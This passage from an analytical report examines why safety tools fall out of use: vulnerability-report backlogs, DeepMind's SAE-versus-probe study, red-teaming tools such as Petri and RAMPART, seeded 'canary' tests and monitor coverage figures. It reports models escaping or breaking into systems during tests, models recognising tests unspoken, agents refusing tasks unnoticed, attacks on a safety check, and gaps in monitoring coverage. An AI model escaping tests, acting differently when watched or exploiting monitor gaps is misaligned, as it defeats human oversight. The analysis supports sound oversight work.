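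Those figures understate how many flaws were fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German technology site, notes that Anthropic's own dashboard counted 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws the dashboard listed as reported, compared with 4% on VulnCheck's count. Many reports were also recent. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November, so about 63% of them were less than two months old. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the comparison, but on either count, maintainers had far more reports than fixes.

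Checking the findings is also a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which the company had manually reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once, so those maintainers had to check the reports themselves.

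A small example shows how this can discourage people even if every finding is correct. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for security work, and needs one hour to assess a finding and four more to fix it. It assesses everything it receives, then spends the remaining time on fixes:

| Findings a week | Hours assessing | Fixes | Added to backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
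| 24 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Once the team receives more than eight findings a week, it fixes fewer flaws as the tool finds more. At 16 findings a week, the team would have 520 unfixed flaws after a year. It could get back to fixing eight a week by leaving half of the new findings unread, so it has a sensible reason to ignore correct warnings.

If a security tool ranked its findings well, the team could read only the most serious ones and still benefit from the rest of the search. Unreliable rankings take away much of that benefit. VulnCheck cites an analysis, repeated by KIberblick, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

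Findings also become less useful as they age. Johnson and colleagues note that a bug is easiest to fix when the developer has just written the code and still remembers how it works, and Google and Facebook later redesigned their analysis systems partly for this reason. By the time anyone acts on a months-old finding, someone else may have reported or fixed the flaw. VulnCheck blames such delays for much of the rise in duplicates in the ledger, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Developers who open a backlog full of stale entries will have less reason to open it again.

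Anthropic also sees different people finding the same flaws more often, and considers this a reason for maintainers to move faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. The company acknowledges that this may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch where it can and to agree on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project.

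The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have described the pressure they face. In the *Daniel's week* letter of October 16, 2026, Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that its latest release came with 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. Fixing them in older versions as well took 55 separate patches. The team stopped work on incoming reports for a few days to finish the release. On October 24, Stenberg wrote that about ten new reports were arriving each day.

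*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that curl would handle reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone could help, and keep only the more serious ones private. All the key maintainers felt overloaded, and over 90% of recent reports had been below high severity. The maintainers still read the reports, so they haven't abandoned the process, but they changed it because they could no longer give every report the same private attention.

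Incorrect findings added to the burden. Poireault quotes a post in which Stenberg said that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Curl is a single project whose maintainers are unusually open about their work, so its experience shows how a backlog can change people's behaviour, but not how often a backlog makes them stop using a tool.

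AI could relieve the shortage by writing fixes as well as finding flaws. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities. The models' patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or changed how the program behaved. The sample was small, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. But a patch that needs careful checking still takes up a maintainer's time.

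A company that controls its code and its staff has more options than a volunteer project. Anthropic said in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The total doesn't show what share of known issues remained, but it suggests that an AI developer can fix flaws in bulk when it assigns people to the work.

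### How far the parallel holds

Engineers at AI developers write code under deadlines, like the developers in these studies, so the complaints about unclear warnings and interrupted work should apply well to alerts about an agent's commands, which an engineer can read and check. The complaints should also apply to alerts about flawed training environments, because an engineer can open a flagged environment, find how a model could cheat, fix the flaw and rerun the check. Anthropic froze environment changes in April, when vetting had fallen behind, in response to much the same problem as curl's.

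Peer influence is harder to carry over to agent monitors. A developer who watches a colleague use static analysis will probably see it find something, even if only a minor bug, while someone who watches a colleague review an agent monitor may see an hour of harmless transcripts. Watching might teach her how to review well, but it could also convince her there is nothing to find.

The parallel is weakest for warnings about the model itself. A developer with a code warning can look at the line, write a test that triggers the flaw, change the code and confirm that the flaw has gone. A researcher may not be able to do any of these things. If an interpretability tool detects signs that a model thinks it is being tested, no single line of code is responsible, and colleagues may disagree about what the signs mean. Another team may have to retrain the model to change its behaviour. If the signs then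 disappear, the researcher still has to work out whether the behaviour has gone or the tool has stopped detecting it.

This makes several of the usual remedies less effective. Smith and colleagues could recommend that toolmakers explain how to fix a flaw, but many model behaviours have no known reliable fix. Hiring more staff would clear the backlog in the example above because each fix takes four hours, but a finding without a known fix stays on the list however many people work on it. Researchers may also never learn which warnings were false, so they can't judge a tool by its precision the way the developers in Ami and colleagues' interviews did.

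A developer that can't fix the problem behind a warning can still restrict what the model may access, delay its release or test it further. But the researcher who reads the warning often lacks the authority to do any of these. She has a practical reason to keep reading warnings only if someone with that authority will consider what she finds.

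## Interpretability tools and red-teaming dashboards

Interpretability tools and red-teaming dashboards rarely interrupt anyone, so false alarms and backlogs explain little about why people stop using them. Researchers may lose interest because the output never changes a decision, another method works as well with less effort, or they can't tell whether to believe the results. Some evidence supports each explanation, but people also keep using tools whose output is misleading.

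### Toolkits for conventional machine learning

The longest record covers toolkits for models that predict outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Some, including Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, check whether a model treats groups of people differently. Others, including SHAP and LIME, estimate which inputs most influenced a prediction.

In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners knew little about such toolkits before 2022, and many first saw one when a researcher showed it to them. Since 2023, practitioners have reported using and adapting the toolkits in their daily work. Some customise SHAP and LIME explanations to show the features that matter most to their stakeholders, and some developers whose employers support fairness testing now do it habitually.

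The toolkits are still poorly suited to many jobs. More than 100 of the 161 papers report that tools and guidelines for responsible AI are too general to apply to real development work. Most fairness toolkits examine a model's predictions, so they give little help with earlier choices, such as how to label the data. They are also little help in finding out whether a chatbot manipulates people during a long conversation. Only 19 of the papers propose something designed for a particular product, field or stage of development.

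A team that discovers a bias after training its model may have no time left to collect different data, so a poorly fitting tool can easily produce output that changes nothing. But a poor fit doesn't make everyone stop using a tool, since reported use rose while the complaints continued. Some practitioners apparently alter the toolkit instead. Others may have given up without any researcher interviewing them about it.

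Some users trust these tools too much, though doubts about the results could also drive people away. According to Deng and colleagues, data scientists in a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues trusted visualisations they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Studies published between 2023 and 2025 found similar misplaced trust. In one, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair.

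These practitioners were still using their tools, but the output changed their work for the worse, since a data scientist with no tool might have stayed suspicious and kept investigating. People may even keep using a reassuring tool longer than one that raises awkward questions. Interpretability specialists understand their methods better than most of these practitioners did, but their results are harder to check because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model contains.

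### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that they were giving less priority to a method they had invested in heavily, after comparing it with a much simpler one.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a user is asking for something harmful. She can collect harmful and harmless prompts, record the model's activations for each, and train a linear probe, which computes

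score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts get high scores. The probe classifies each prompt but doesn't show why it was classified that way.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second neural network that rewrites the same activations as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

M can exceed 100,000, but for any piece of text nearly all the strengths f are zero. Researchers call these components latents and hope that each will match a concept a person can name, such as violence. An SAE needs no labelled examples, so it might reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

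The DeepMind team had no list of true concepts against which to check an SAE's output. It reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious tasks, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make some useful task easier. It chose the task of detecting harmful requests and used the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The data included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

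The probes learned from 4,046 examples, and the team checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind. A harder test used 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. The team expected a probe that could use only a few latents to do best on the harder test, because it would have to rely on the main concepts and ignore accidental differences between the datasets. The results went the other way:

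| Method | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Probe on a single latent | Could not fit the training examples | Worse |
| Probe on about 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse with the SAE's reconstruction of the activations than with the originals, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

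The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the dataset. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe could have scored well by learning to spot questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. The linear probe outperformed the SAEs in that comparison, but its success was partly due to them.

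The team stopped prioritising improvements to SAEs and turned to other problems, such as comparing models and studying deliberately deceptive ones. It had replaced SAEs for one job but still used them occasionally to explore puzzling behaviour and faulty data. This is strong evidence that a method that needs fewer resources can displace an interpretability tool. However, the people who switched were researchers choosing what to study, and engineers with a release to finish may be less willing to compare the methods.

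### Whether the comparison was fair

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into readable concepts without losing information, might not produce a better classifier. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they rely on only a few concepts. Its negative result would be evidence against interpretability in general helping with this kind of task, and Marks saw no strong reason to have expected it to help.

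Another reader pointed out that the team had labelled examples of exactly what it was looking for, the case best suited to a linear probe. An SAE's reconstruction always loses some information, so a probe that uses its latents starts at a disadvantage.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had based its change of direction on more than one experiment. Other groups had got poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. The team member added that SAEs had known defects, such as missing some concepts, and that most of their successes seemed contrived. The team member thought an interpretable method could reasonably perform slightly worse than a probe, but that such a clear gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

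Marks and the team disagreed most about what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated, and more to overseeing a model when nobody can collect examples that isolate the bad behaviour. For instance, one model might report what it believes and another what it thinks its user believes. Their answers are identical whenever the user is right, so it is hard to build a dataset that separates them. A commenter doubted that this would often happen in practice, because researchers could probably produce the examples if they put as much effort into making data as into interpretability.

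Marks's best evidence came from an earlier experiment on a model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. Researchers used interpretability to remove the influence of gender without any examples labelled for that purpose. But simply deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepted that this made the result less convincing.

An engineer who knows what danger she is looking for and has examples of it therefore has good reason to use a probe instead of the SAE. The comparison is much less informative if she doesn't know what to look for.

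Later research has mostly added to the doubts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets and found that they seldom beat other methods. The exceptions were mainly cases where the labels were very unreliable, and perhaps cases where data were scarce. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in the data, the one task at which SAEs had succeeded at DeepMind. This study and DeepMind's aren't independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative. However, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology.

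*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were all known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data, a standard measure of quality. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result gives researchers a reason to distrust an SAE that appears to work.

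### Interpretability before a release

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, interpretability tools found signs that the easier method, reading the model's visible reasoning, would have missed. In about 29% of transcripts, only the tools found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. Those signs affect how far a developer can trust the test results.

Trust is still a problem because nobody can confirm which signs were right. Researchers could make a test more realistic and see whether the internal signs fade and the behaviour changes. If both happen, that would be good evidence that the signs mean what they seem to mean.

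Researchers need tools that measure how often models recognise a test without saying so, because transcripts don't show this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an effort to make a set of safety tests harder to recognise. The company judged the effort by how often models said they were in a test. It expected unspoken recognition to fall as well, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

One published result doesn't show that the tools affected a decision to release a model, or that researchers will use them on the next model. But an assessment before every release gives researchers a regular occasion to use the tools.

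Linear probes seem better suited to continuous monitoring because they need little compute to run on every request and, once deployed, don't depend on a researcher choosing to open them. In 2025 the DeepMind team expected them to have many practical uses in monitoring advanced models for unsafe behaviour, but that prediction is weaker evidence than a record of a probe in regular use. If a probe sends its flags to people, it also becomes another source of alerts, with the same problems of precision and workload.

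### Who runs red-teaming tools repeatedly

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one of the clearest public records of repeated use. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment. Another model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with a harmful request. Each test begins with a seed instruction, which briefly describes the scenario the auditor should create. The announcement, *Petri*, reports tests of 14 models with 111 of these instructions.

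Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Each new model gives both organisations a reason to run the tool again.

Microsoft (2024) says that its toolkit, PyRIT, began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts, and that its AI Red Team added features as it needed them. The team attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. In one exercise on a Copilot product, it generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the responses within hours, which would have taken weeks by hand. Microsoft still wanted people to look for blind spots and investigate the weak points that the software found.

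The Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* puts the 2025 number at more than 100. The operations combined human and automated attacks, so these totals don't show how often anyone used PyRIT.

Microsoft (2025) counted more than 80 red-team operations on more than 100 products by October 2024, so the team probably tested few products more than once. A red team can use a tool every week while each product team sees its results only once. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, far more than its specialists could attack one at a time.

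AISI's Inspect is a more general framework for building and running tests of AI models. AISI spent two years building its own testing systems around Inspect, which is good evidence that at least one organisation kept using it. In June 2026, AISI released parts of those systems as an "Engineering Playbook" and promised to keep updating it.

All three tools still have someone to look after them:

| Tool | Who maintains it | Best evidence of repeated use |
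|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft | The AI Red Team's own work since 2022 |
| Inspect | AISI and Meridian Labs | AISI's two years of building on it |
| Petri | Meridian Labs, formerly Anthropic | Assessments of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 |

Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people would see Petri's results as independent of any AI developer. Meridian Labs has since published several small updates, including one that lets users select particular scenarios. The transfer may make the results more credible, but Petri's new maintainers don't have to use it to assess the next Claude model, so they may be slower to notice when it no longer works well for that purpose.

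Download counts are much weaker evidence. *PyRIT*, a page about the toolkit by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026. A company's build system may download a fresh copy every time it tests software. If 100 teams' build systems each did this 27 times a day, they would produce 81,000 downloads in 30 days, even if nobody read the results. Download counts also leave out repeated use of a copy that is already installed, such as by a researcher who runs it every day.

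Announcements have the same weakness. Microsoft's (2025) description of a red-teaming agent in its Foundry product, which uses PyRIT, shows that customers could run the tests, but not that they ran them more than once. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* refers to extensive use by Microsoft and other model developers, which is evidence of adoption but not of what they did with the results.

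### What happens to a finding

Even good red-team work can have little effect if the findings stay in a document. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) acknowledges that lessons from its exercises "tend to stay locked inside individual engagement reports." An attack that works on one product will often work on another with small changes, but engineers on the second product may never see the report. Red teams also examine a product only after its developers have built most of it, so fixing a design mistake can mean starting again.

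PyRIT alone doesn't solve this. Microsoft's *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* describes PyRIT as a set of building blocks and explains how a team can add the software needed to block a release when a test fails.

RAMPART, which Microsoft released in May 2026, builds that connection into ordinary development. An engineer writes a test based on a red team's finding, such as an email containing hidden instructions for an agent. The test then runs whenever someone changes the agent's code, and the team can block any change that fails. Engineers treat failures as bugs. The result appears when someone is deciding whether to accept a change, so nobody has to remember to open a dashboard.

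Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that Microsoft used RAMPART internally before releasing it. In its announcement, Microsoft doesn't say how many findings became tests, or how many tests were later deleted or switched off.

Blocking changes that fail tests could give engineers a new reason to switch the tests off. Agents don't behave the same way every time, so RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a rule such as "safe in at least 80 percent of runs." Suppose a team runs each test ten times under this rule. An agent that behaves safely in 90% of runs should pass, but it would fail about 7% of the time by chance. With 50 such tests, three or four would fail on a typical change, even if the change made the agent no less safe. Engineers would soon learn to rerun the tests until they passed.

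With ten runs per test, the team would also miss real problems. An agent that was safe in only 70% of runs would still pass any one of these tests about 38% of the time. With 100 runs per test, that chance falls below 2%, and the 50 tests together would produce only about one mistaken failure in every 25 changes. But the team would need 5,000 runs for each change instead of 500. It might save time by running the full set only before a release, but it would then learn about problems later. An 80% rule is also lenient if an attacker can try the same trick repeatedly.

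Reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. Microsoft's transparency report says its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in using one AI system to grade another, which can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. An engineer who reads a few transcripts and disagrees with the grades has good reason to stop trusting the total score, while someone who sees only the total may keep trusting it, much as Kaur's data scientists trusted their charts.

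### How a set of tests goes stale

A dashboard that still works can become useless when the systems it tests change. Microsoft released an earlier red-teaming tool, Counterfit, in 2021 for conventional machine learning. When the company began testing generative AI, it found that Counterfit no longer met its needs and switched to PyRIT for that work. Smaller changes can have a similar effect. If developers give an agent access to email, tests written for an agent that could only read documents will keep passing without covering the risks of email access.

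RAMPART lets engineers add a test in the same code change that gives an agent a new ability. Clarity, which Microsoft released with RAMPART, helps teams think through a product's design and possible failures before building it. Clarity tracks how the resulting documents depend on one another, so when someone changes the problem description, it suggests revisiting the failure analysis.

Tests also become saturated, which means nearly every model passes them. In the January 2026 results for Petri, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely helped with misuse or deceived users, while earlier models did both much more often. Anthropic's researchers sometimes try a new scenario on an older model that misbehaves more readily, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find out whether the scenario can provoke bad behaviour at all.

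The attacks on Claude Code's automated safety check show that a perfect score can be misleading. All 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts on the Claude models failed, but they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and repetitions of one scenario may all succeed or fail for the same reason. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% for attacks of the same kind. Other kinds of attack could succeed more often, as some of Apollo Research's did.

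A manager who sees zero successful attacks at every release has little reason to keep looking at the number, and the tests no longer help anyone compare two good models. They may still be worth running automatically, since a later change could make an old attack work again.

Tests can also go stale in a different way when models recognise them, because good scores may then not reflect how the models behave in normal use. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many of the scenarios to be more plausible and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise unrealistic messages before the tested model sees them. In Claude models, the rewritten scenarios reduced spoken recognition of tests by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%, which left about half of it.

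The changes had a drawback in scenarios that give the model an opportunity to take drastic action nobody requested. Several models took such action less often after the rewrite, but Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that the opportunities now came later and among more routine material, so some models had probably overlooked them. On a dashboard, the drop would look like an improvement in the models' behaviour.

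Adding scenarios can also distort a trend. Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios to the original 111, for a total of 181. Suppose a model misbehaves in 11 of the original scenarios and 21 of the new ones. Its rate would rise from about 10% to 18% even though the model hadn't changed. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. A fair comparison requires running the older models through the new set too. With two auditors and three judges, that takes 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores per model, and the runs have to be repeated whenever the scenarios change.

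## How to tell whether a tool is still really used

Software counts installations, logins and closed alerts automatically, but all three figures overstate use. An installation shows only that somebody once set the tool up. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological filters were in place for eleven months without checking any of its contractors' traffic. An engineer may log in to a dashboard only because a weekly meeting starts with it. A reviewer can close an alert without reading it, or read it and wrongly dismiss it, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some flawed training environments. The count of closed alerts includes these mistakes along with the fixes.

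A tool's total number of users can also rise while people are giving it up. Suppose 100 engineers adopt a dashboard every month, and 40% of its users drop it each month. In the third month it has 196 users, nearly twice as many as in the first, although only 36 of the original 100 are left.

### Following a group of adopters

A team can group people by the month they adopted the tool and follow each group, or cohort, to separate new users from lasting ones. Plotting the share of a cohort still using the tool after each week gives a survival curve, a type of graph best known from medical research on how long patients live.

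Some engineers stop using a dashboard because they have moved to a job where they don't need it. Statisticians treat such people as censored, which means they count as users until they move and then drop out of the calculation. This avoids wrongly counting them as having abandoned the dashboard or assuming they would have used it forever.

Suppose 100 engineers adopt a dashboard, and 70 still open it every week after 12 weeks. Of the other 30, 20 stopped using it and 10 changed jobs, which for simplicity they did at the end of a four-week period:

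| Weeks | Users at start | Stopped | Changed jobs | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 90.0% |
| 5–8 | 85 | 6 | 5 | 92.9% |
| 9–12 | 74 | 4 | 0 | 94.6% |

Multiplying the shares gives the height of the curve after 12 weeks:

0.900 × 0.929 × 0.946 ≈ 0.79

The raw figure of 70% therefore understates retention, which is about 79% if the engineers who changed jobs would otherwise have been as likely as their colleagues to keep using the tool. If some of them moved partly to escape the checks on their work, the true figure is lower, though it can't be below 70%.

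The team also has to decide when to count someone as having stopped using the tool. One missed week may only be a holiday, so four missed weeks in a row would be a safer rule, but the team would then learn about each departure a month late. Under either rule, an engineer who opens the dashboard every week without reading it still counts as a user.

### From findings to decisions

The acted-on rate is the share of a tool's findings that lead to a fix, an escalation or a recorded decision. It measures real use better than retention does, because someone has to act on the output. A recorded decision should count only if it includes a reason, because otherwise a reviewer who dismissed every alert with one click would score 100%.

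If the team counts only fixes and escalations, a low acted-on rate may be healthy. In the earlier example of a monitor with 209 alerts a day, only about 4% are real, so a perfect reviewer would escalate about 4%. A rise to 10% could mean that the monitor had improved or that reviewers had become nervous. The team could find out which by having a second person recheck a random sample of escalated and dismissed alerts. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags on training environments, which should prevent some mistakes but would also tend to raise the acted-on rate, whether or not the extra flags were right.

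The time from alert to decision shows whether people respond soon enough to matter. A team that looks only at closed alerts will overestimate how quickly people respond. If a reviewer closes 95 of 100 alerts within a minute and leaves the five hardest open for a month, the median time for closed alerts is under a minute. The open alerts are censored, like the engineers who changed jobs, so a survival curve works here too and would show 5% of alerts still undecided after a month.

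A prompt response to an alert doesn't help much if the alert comes late. In August 2026 Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January. Anthropic had begun looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the one from January. Measuring response time from the first alert would leave out roughly seven months. In a milder case, described in an article on the trading platform Webull, Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

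### Planting problems to see who catches them

Real problems are too rare to show how often people miss them. A seeded test gets around this by placing a known problem in the normal flow of work, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a planted command. Mitchell and colleagues call such items "canaries" and suggest that employers could give reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or more training.

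Suppose 20 of the 100 engineers who adopted the dashboard have acted on a finding, and its reviewers catch 6 of 20 seeded problems. The team now has three measures of the same tool, at 70%, 20% and 30%.

The 70% of adopters who still open the dashboard haven't visibly given it up. But they may not be reading it, and some may have been required to open it.

The 20% who have acted on a finding are good evidence that the output changed what some people did, though not that they did the right thing. This figure is a share of engineers, whereas the acted-on rate is a share of findings. It is also hard to judge without knowing how many engineers had anything to act on. Twenty is an excellent result if the dashboard showed findings to only 25 of the 100 engineers, but if all 100 received a serious finding, 80 did nothing about it.

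Only the 30% catch rate measures what people miss, but it comes from just 20 tests. Its 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is roughly 15% to 52%, so reviewers could be missing anywhere from about half of such problems to 85% of them. If they caught 10 of the next 20, the improvement could easily be luck. With the same 30% rate over 200 tests, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

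The interval is also valid only if the tests are independent. If one tired reviewer saw all 20 problems, the result would be weak evidence of how her colleagues perform. The catch rate for planted problems also doesn't apply to real problems that look different.

The team can learn more by tracing the 14 misses, because a low catch rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped using the tool. If they never opened a missed item, they are neglecting the tool. If they approved it within a second or two, they have probably slipped into nominal use. But if they read it carefully and judged it harmless, they are still using the tool and need better information or training.

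### Fake threats in airport screening

Airports have long used a seeded test called threat image projection. While a screener inspects bags, the system sometimes adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. When she reports it, she learns immediately that it was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports follow European Union rules requiring screeners who catch too few fakes to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

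The practice clearly measures attention, but whether it also keeps attention up is less certain. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) says it improves vigilance, but cites earlier studies rather than testing this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that it has so far been used mainly for training and monitoring. They tested in the laboratory whether planted targets help people find real ones.

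In the first experiment, students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones, and false alarms remained rare.

Later experiments showed that the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both T and O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes that shared features with the letter planted most often, but didn't inspect more shapes per display. The benefit seemed to come from making the target appear more common, not from the feedback alone.

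This evidence comes from students searching for letters, a task that takes much less judgement than reading an agent's transcript. If the result carries over, reviewers who often see planted password thefts may get better at noticing password thefts, but no better at noticing an agent that quietly weakens a safety test.

The experiment also planted many targets, raising the share of displays containing a T from 10% to 25%. In the example with 209 alerts a day, 9 of them real, the team would have to plant about 50 more a day for 23% of alerts to be real or planted. At five minutes per alert, this would add more than four hours of review a day. A few planted alerts a week would eventually be enough to measure attention but would probably do little to raise it.

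Planted problems must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from a European airport. They judged that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The airport's screeners caught 88% of the fakes on average, but they might catch a smaller share of real weapons if they recognised some fakes as fakes. Reviewers of AI agents could similarly learn to recognise the style of planted transcripts, especially if the same model wrote them all.

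### Signs that attention is fading

Between seeded tests, a developer can watch for changes in how people review. Mitchell and colleagues list several warning signs, but each can also have an innocent cause.

- **Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.** The reviewer may have stopped reading. She may also have become faster with practice, or the tool's summaries may have improved.
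- **Review time doesn't rise when the agent's work gets more complex.** She may be giving everything the same quick glance, or she may have learned which few actions in a long transcript matter.
- **Reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time.** They may be giving in to it, but the agent may also be making fewer mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who no longer asks may have lost interest, or the tool may now show her that information from the start.

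Their paper argues for using these signs but doesn't test how well they predict missed dangers. A developer could test this by planting problems of constant difficulty and comparing the signs with how many problems reviewers catch. If review time halves and reviewers still catch as many, they have probably become more efficient. A drop in the number caught would more likely mean that they are paying less attention. The developer would need many more than 20 tests to detect anything but a very large drop.

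### What outsiders would need to know

Regulators, researchers and the public can't run seeded tests inside an AI company, so they depend on what it publishes. GovAI's report on offline monitoring, written during a 2026 fellowship, recommends that companies disclose:

1. the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the monitoring system sends to human review;
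3. the share of those transcripts that reviewers escalate;
4. the delay between an attack and its detection.

Multiplying the three shares gives a rough estimate of how much the whole system catches. Suppose a company monitors 25% of outputs and its monitor flags 91% of synthetic attacks. A later filter keeps 80% of the flagged attacks, so about 73% reach a person, and reviewers escalate 30% of those. The system as a whole would catch

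0.25 × 0.73 × 0.30 ≈ 0.055, or about 5%.

Someone who knew only the 91% figure would think the system was much safer than it was. The delay also matters, because a company that detects an attack after three months may be able to do little except investigate.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes some figures on how much its monitors check. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, one of the company's two offline monitors checked 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of everything else. The blog also reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had since expanded offline monitoring to cover most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

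A low sampling rate can still give a good chance of noticing a long incident. If a company sampled 0.2% of requests at random, it would have about an 86% chance of picking at least one from an incident spanning 1,000 requests. But a single request may look harmless without the others, so outsiders also need to know how much context the monitor gets.

Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company reports few incidents because its agents behave well or because its monitoring misses misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI objects that this shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic in its follow-up letter which period, models and types of evaluation the company's search of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it found were the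 only ones.

Companies have a reason to withhold some details, since a person or a model could use them to avoid detection. Anthropic removes text from its public risk reports if it expects the text to increase the risk of misuse, but promises to show the removed text to some external reviewers. GovAI's figures would reveal less than a description of a specific flaw, though coverage for each type of deployment would still show where monitoring is thinnest.

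Outside testers can examine what a company doesn't publish. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in February and March. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them, according to ai.rud.is.

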